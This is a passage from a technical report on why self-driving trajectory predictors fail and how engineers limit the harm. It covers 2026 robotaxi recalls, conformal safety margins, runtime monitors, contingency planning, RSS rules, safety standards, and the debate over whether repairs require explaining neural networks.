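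Avride reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, that its software could merge or swerve without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. It attributed this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". Zoox used a similar phrase, but Avride applied it to a manoeuvre and did not mention a forecast. A car might change lanes into another vehicle because it forecast that the vehicle would slow down, but it might also have failed to detect the vehicle or given too little weight to the risk.

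Avride was more open about its remedy than Cruise, Waymo or Zoox. Between January and March 2026 it released updates that restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict, and it finished installing them on 27 April. A later update, which Avride was still installing in August, warns the human operator of a possible collision. Restricting manoeuvres can make the car safer even if nobody knows why it chose the bad ones, but the restrictions may fail if the software doesn't recognise the conflict.

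Other recalls in 2026, as described, involved problems with recognising road conditions or following instructions more than forecasting another road user's path. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems over flooded roads, and in June it issued another recall over construction zones on freeways. In July, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covered 105 robotaxis that might not detect heavy smoke. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

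Waymo pointed to a particular design choice in its recall over school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reported that cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again too early, and it referred to features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. NHTSA's later inquiry is about whether the fix worked rather than about prediction. It began in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

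### How common such crashes are

These recalls don't show how often wrong forecasts cause crashes. A company writes a recall report only after deciding that a fault is serious enough for a recall, and it decides whether to name prediction as the problem. A forecast may also contribute to a crash that the company attributes to something else, such as another driver's mistake.

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth that of human drivers. This figure covers pedestrian crashes from every cause, so it doesn't measure how the cars handle a case such as the towed pickup, and a fleet with a low overall crash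 rate can still fail repeatedly in one unusual scene.

Earlier crash records are also hard to sort by cause. Uber gave the NTSB records of 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Some could have followed unnecessary braking, as in the Zoox case, but the NTSB's summary doesn't include the causes.

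As a fleet grows, its cars meet rare scenes more often. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet a once-in-10-million-mile scene about every five weeks. Waymo's recall over the towed pickup covered 444 driving systems, and its November 2026 recall covered about ten times as many vehicles. A prediction fault that might not show up for years in a small fleet could therefore cause several collisions in a large one before engineers identify it.

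## Limiting the harm of errors that cannot be explained

Engineers who cannot find out why a predictor fails can still make its failures less dangerous. They can add a margin to each forecast, check during the drive whether events match it, postpone manoeuvres that depend on it, or limit the vehicle with rules that do not use it.

### Adding a margin based on past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Engineers run the trained predictor on recordings not used in its training and measure how far each forecast missed. Suppose they collect 99 of these calibration errors for positions two seconds ahead and want a margin that will be large enough 90 per cent of the time. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 1.8 metres, they draw a circle of radius 1.8 metres around every later two-second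 forecast.

The 90th error is the right one because the next error will join the 99 earlier ones to make 100. If the new scene comes from the same mix of traffic as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of ranking 90th or lower. For $N$ calibration errors and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the margin is the error with rank

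$$p=\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument makes no assumption about the network's design or the spread that it states for its own forecasts. A poor predictor simply gets a wide margin.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these margins into a planner. If the ego vehicle must stay at least $\epsilon$ metres from a pedestrian, the planner has to keep its own position $x_\tau$ at each future step $\tau$ far enough from the forecast position $\hat y_\tau$ to allow for the margin $C_\tau$ as well:

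$$\lVert x_\tau-\hat y_\tau\rVert\ge \epsilon+C_\tau .$$

A collision at any step is a failure, so all the margins along a path have to hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the accepted failure probability by the number of steps. For 95 per cent safety over 20 steps, each margin may fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, which requires at least 399 calibration errors. With 99 errors, the formula requires the 100th smallest, which does not exist, so the margin becomes infinite.

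The division makes the margins larger than necessary, because a forecast that misses at one step usually misses at the next too. In a test with three simulated pedestrians and a 95 per cent target, the true paths stayed inside the margins in 498 of 500 cases. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the distance limit in 1 of 100 runs, where the method allows 5. To make the planner work in CARLA, the researchers used the smallest margin they had calculated for each forecast length and let the planner relax the distance limit, so the proof does not cover the CARLA result.

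### An average over easy and hard scenes

The 90 per cent is an average over all scenes. Suppose a tenth of scenes involve unusual behaviour. If the margin is large enough in 30 per cent of those scenes and 96.7 per cent of the others, the overall figure is $0.1\times30+0.9\times96.7=90$ per cent, so the method meets its target even though the margin is too small in 70 per cent of unusual scenes.

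More data of the same kind won't remove this problem. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of crash injuries, cites an example from work on predicting molecular properties, in which overall coverage met its target but coverage of the rarer class fell far below it.

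Engineers can calibrate separately for each type of scene. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) recommends this because forecast errors were larger in complex, interactive traffic. In the molecule study, separate calibration restored the rare class's coverage with a modest drawback. But each group needs its own calibration errors, at least 9 for a 90 per cent target and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent. Engineers also have to define the groups in advance, and they had little reason to create one for pickups towed backwards at an angle before Waymo's cars hit such a pickup.

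### When the ego vehicle's driving changes the errors

The ranking argument also fails if the new scenes differ from the calibration scenes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes. The ego vehicle can also cause a difference, because people react to it. If engineers collect errors while the car drives slowly and then let it drive faster, pedestrians will behave differently. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the car's actions do not change what pedestrians do, and suggested that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively.

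Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. Calibration on a pedestrian who did not react gave a margin of 0.54 metres. Once the pedestrian did react, the share of paths inside the margin fell from the 90 per cent target to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed at first, because the errors used to recalibrate came from the previous plan.

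Their repair adds an allowance for how much the pedestrian's path can change when the car's plan changes. If $q_j$ is the margin measured under plan $\pi_j$, the margin for the next plan must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert ,$$

where $\beta$ limits how strongly the pedestrian reacts. The researchers started with a deliberately large margin and reduced it over successive rounds of 1,000 runs each. It settled at about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

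The collapse to nearly zero probably overstates the danger, since this pedestrian left the margin by moving away from the car. But on a real street, someone may see the car slow down and step out in front of it. The repair also depends on $\beta$, which the researchers could derive from the equations of their simulated pedestrian, but nobody has such equations for real pedestrians.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate in rounds until the margins stop changing. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. They prove that the process settles if the car's driving and the margins each respond weakly enough to changes in the other. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such a proof does not guarantee coverage after each update. A fleet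 using the method would therefore drive without a coverage guarantee until the margins settled.

### Monitoring the forecast during the drive

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the predictor while the vehicle is moving. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes one that raises an alarm only when a wrong forecast makes things worse for the ego vehicle. It should raise an alarm when another car unexpectedly turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but not when that car unexpectedly turns away.

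The monitor uses the planner's cost, which rises as the situation becomes less safe. At each planning cycle, the predictor supplies $M$ possible futures for each agent, and the monitor calculates the cost of each future at every moment it covers. When each moment arrives, the monitor calculates the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if at most $n$ of the predicted costs for that moment are higher. The calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already computed most of the numbers. The alarm also identifies the agent that caused it.

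The guarantee concerns costs that lie in the top fraction $p$ of what the predictor expected. The probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With 59 sampled futures, $p=0.05$ and an alarm only when the observed cost is at least as high as all 59, the limit on false alarms is $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8 per cent. The limits on false alarms and missed alarms add up to 100 per cent, so the limit on missed alarms is about 95 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is also relative to the predictor's own distribution. If a predictor spreads its forecasts so widely that some futures include a crash, even a dangerous turn may not look surprising.

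Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,568 forecasts from simulated drives in nuPlan, with Trajectron++ as the predictor. They labelled harmful errors by looking at plots of the true and forecast paths, and found them in 3.5 per cent of the cases. The table shows the best setting for four of the detectors they compared.

| Detector | False alarms | Harmful errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-cost monitor | 8.4% | 7.9% |
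| Short time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case check (reachability) | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Low likelihood of the true path | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Harmful errors were so rare that most alarms would still be false. At these rates, the monitor would catch about 83 of the 90 harmful errors and raise about 208 false alarms. If the vehicle braked hard at every alarm, it would brake needlessly more than twice as often as it braked for a harmful error.

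The researchers chose the best setting using the test data. When they used only the formula to limit missed alarms to 5 per cent, the monitor missed 13.9 per cent. The formula treated a cost as alarming if it was in the top 5 per cent of the costs expected from the predictor's forecasts, while the people labelling the data counted a wider range of errors as harmful. The best setting treated about the top 35 per cent as alarming.

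A monitor of this type can respond only after an agent starts to deviate from the forecast. The car approaching a pedestrian at 54 km/h could still stop in time when the correction came 0.25 seconds late, but not when it came 0.5 seconds late. The vehicle also needs a safe way to respond. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal margins with a fallback controller that takes over in unfamiliar scenes.

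### Keeping an early action safe under several futures

A contingency planner, which gives its plans for all modes the same opening, can be required to stay safe in every one of them. If $u$ is the shared opening action and $v_k$ is the continuation for mode $k$, the planner solves

$$\min_{u,\,v_1,\dots,v_K}\ \sum_k w_k\,C(u,v_k,k)\quad\text{such that } (u,v_k)\text{ is safe in mode }k\text{ for every }k .$$

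Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 35 metres ahead. Within a second the pedestrian will either step out or turn away. If the vehicle keeps its speed for that second, takes another half-second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 15 + 7.5 + 18.75 = 41.25 metres to stop, which is too far. If it instead brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the start, it covers 20.25 metres in the first 1.5 seconds and slows to 12 metres per second. Braking at 6 m/s² from there takes 12 more metres, for a total of 32.25 metres, so the vehicle can stop in time if the pedestrian steps out. If the pedestrian turns away, the vehicle has lost only 3 metres per second of speed.

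The weights $w_k$ do not affect the safety condition, so a badly calibrated probability does little harm as long as the planner keeps the mode in its list. That may be why Bouzidi and colleagues' contingency planner drove better than the simpler planner with every predictor they tried. The method can't protect against a future that is missing from the list. A predictor that outputs only six modes may leave out a possible future, and planners often drop the least probable modes to save computation.

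Covering more futures also leaves fewer acceptable paths. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that looks for a single path. The method found no acceptable path in 11.2 per cent of cases when the path had to stay clear of each agent's most probable mode, and in 22.6 per cent when it had to stay clear of every mode with a probability of at least 0.1. A contingency planner has an easier task because its plans for different futures share only the opening action, but in dense traffic stopping may still be its best option.

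### Rules that do not use the forecast

Some safety layers ignore the learned forecast and work from measured positions, measured speeds and limits on what other road users can do. The best known is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

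$$d_{\min}=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_f$ is the speed of the car ahead and $\rho$ is the ego vehicle's response time. The rule assumes that the ego vehicle might accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and then brakes at $b$ or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the ego vehicle has to brake. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden areas.

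With both cars at 15 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a=2$, $b=4$ and $b_f=8$ m/s², the minimum gap is about 26 metres. If the ego vehicle can reliably brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 15 metres. The formula does not use a forecast, so a predictor that wrongly expects the car ahead to speed up cannot shorten the gap. A rule like this might have helped the Cruise car that hit the bus, because the slowing rear section was in full view.

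The rule relies on its assumptions instead of the network. If $b$ is too high for a wet road, the gap is too short. If the assumptions are very cautious, other drivers will keep cutting into the 26-metre gap and the vehicle will keep braking to restore it. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the assumptions about other road users that a safety model of this type should consider.

Reachability analysis is more cautious. It calculates every position that an agent could reach, or every situation from which an agent could force a collision. Suppose a person stands on the pavement 3 metres from the ego vehicle's path and could run at 2.5 metres per second. They could be in its path after 1.2 seconds. If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, it is guaranteed to pass first or stop in time only at speeds up to 8.4 metres per second, about 30 km/h. A vehicle following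 this rule would have to slow down for almost everyone walking near the kerb, although hardly any of them will run into the road.

This caution explains why the reachability detector in Farid and colleagues' test missed slightly fewer harmful errors than their monitor did but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Needless braking is also a hazard. Zoox issued a recall in 2025 after a motorcyclist ran into the back of a car that was braking hard.

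### Checking and refining a frozen planner's path

The October 2026 method by Hu and colleagues combines a check based on forecasts with one that does not use them. It leaves the learned planner unchanged and needs no further training. The planner proposes a three-second path. An optimiser then improves it from several starting points, such as braking, accelerating or steering aside, rewarding progress and penalising closeness to other agents' forecast positions. A geometric test then draws a box around the ego vehicle and each agent at every step and rejects any path on which two boxes come within 5 centimetres of each other. The vehicle follows the remaining path with the lowest cost. If none remains, it follows the centre of its route.

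All of this still depends on the planner's forecasts of other agents. The independent part is a forward radar that limits the vehicle's speed whenever it measures an obstacle getting closer:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{b^2\rho^2+2b\,(d-m)}-b\rho .$$

The researchers set the assumed braking rate $b$ to 4 m/s², the reaction time $\rho$ to 0.4 seconds and the stopping margin $m$ to 2 metres. With these values, an obstacle at a distance $d$ of 30 metres limits the vehicle to about 13.5 metres per second, and one at 12 metres limits it to about 7.5, regardless of the forecast.

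They tested the method in CARLA with VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark.

| Measure | VAD alone | With refinement and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 42.26 | 55.89 |
| Average share of route completed | 55.69% | 71.51% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |

On the first 36 routes, the full method had 10 collisions. It had 17 without the geometric test, and 16 without the radar limit and the smoother braking that came with it. Both checks seem to help, although the numbers are small. Removing the reward for progress cut collisions to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. Some of that drop in collisions may have come from the car stalling before it reached the danger.

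The planner still had 97 collisions on 220 deliberately difficult routes, so the method reduces the harm from a weak planner but does not make it safe. The radar covers only the area ahead and would miss a pedestrian approaching from the side. The refinement also added about 100 milliseconds to the planner's 132, which is too slow for the simulator's 20 control steps a second. The simulator paused until the computation finished, but real traffic would keep moving.

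### What standards and laws ask

The main safety standards for cars require evidence that a learned component is safe but don't generally require an explanation of each output. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the design is inadequate, such as those from a wrong forecast. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. The standard doesn't define those criteria for AI or give specific guidance on designing AI functions.

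Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote before ISO had finished ISO/PAS 8800, a document meant to fill this gap. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. The document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A second part on general requirements was also proposed, but its ISO catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2026), has listed the proposal as abandoned since 16 March 2026.

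UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard sets no pass mark and does not prescribe a technology. A manufacturer could support its case with explanations of its predictor or with other evidence.

The United Nations now takes a similar approach. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules include UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval, and a parallel technical regulation for countries that do not use the UN approval system. Regulation 185 is not yet in force because, under the 1958 agreement on vehicle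 approval, a new regulation takes effect no earlier than six months after the UN notifies the member countries.

The draft sent to the forum required a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). The session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs describe the rules as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at Warwick, called the approach technology-neutral (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). Such a rule has no special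 requirement for neural networks, so a manufacturer can probably satisfy it without being able to explain a particular forecast by its predictor.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, rely on similar evidence: an assessment of the safety concept, an audit, tests and reports from vehicles in service. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains transparency duties for high-risk systems, but most don't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so someone hit by a robotaxi can't use it to demand the reasons for a forecast.

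### Whether a repair needs an explanation

The law therefore leaves open whether developers should be able to explain their models' predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations. He said that people can't explain how they do most things either, and that regulators should judge AI by its performance. In his view, a self-driving car that has far fewer accidents than human drivers is a good thing even if nobody quite knows how it works.

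Kuznietsov and colleagues disagree. They write that safety-relevant systems such as autonomous vehicles cannot fully rely on black boxes, because nobody can currently certify them as safe. They regard explanation as necessary but not sufficient, and one of its uses is to help developers find and correct malfunctions. Applied to repairs, the case for explanation has four premises:

1. A repair should cover every scene that sets off the same fault, not only the recorded one.
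2. The cause inside the network determines which scenes those are.
3. Tests reach only the scenes that someone has recorded or thought of.
4. Explanation methods can find the cause.

Someone who shares Hinton's view can reject the demand that a repair cover every such scene, because the total number of injuries is what matters to the public, and a fleet with one unrepaired fault may still be much safer than human drivers. Waymo, for example, reports a rate of injury crashes with pedestrians one-twelfth that of human drivers. But a fleet repeats its faults. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is little help in predicting what will happen with the next pickup. Crash statistics can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, but not that a particular repair worked.

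The claim that the cause lies inside the network is the most doubtful, because engineers have sometimes found the scope of a fault without looking inside. Schöller and colleagues traced their pedestrian network's error to the direction of walking in the training data without interpreting any parameters. Salehi and colleagues removed most of their predictors' sensitivity to noisy tracks by retraining on such tracks. But describing a fault from outside can also fail to identify its cause. When Bahari and colleagues retrained on bent roads, most of the off-road forecasts remained uncorrected, and they could not determine why from their test.

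Testing is limited partly because it takes so many miles to show that a fault is rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet needs about 30 million miles without it. At 2 million miles a week, that takes 15 weeks, and all of that evidence arrives after the repaired software is on the road. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no worse than that of US drivers. After a major software update, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. Simulation can supply thousands of variations on a recorded crash in a night, which reduces the need for road miles when engineers already know about a fault, but it doesn't help with scenes that nobody has thought to simulate.

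The weakest part of the case for explanation today is the premise that explanation methods can find the cause of an error. Attribution scores changed when researchers retrained the same network, and driving models generated explanations that did not control their paths. An engineer who trusted such an explanation could make a repair that covers the wrong scenes and feel more confident in it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts this criticism but argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that developers of high-stakes systems should stop trying to explain black boxes and build models that people can understand from the start. So far, trajectory predictors built that way have either lost accuracy or let information bypass the interpretable part.

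Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua take a position between the two sides. They agree that statistics can't settle the matter, and estimate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles. They proposed the RSS rules instead of a readable predictor. The minimum gap prevents a rear-end collision whatever made the forecast wrong, as long as perception is correct and the assumptions about braking hold. A developer can therefore show that a repair is complete for this whole class of failures without knowing the mechanism. Developers would still need to check whether the car can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road, which they can do on a test track.
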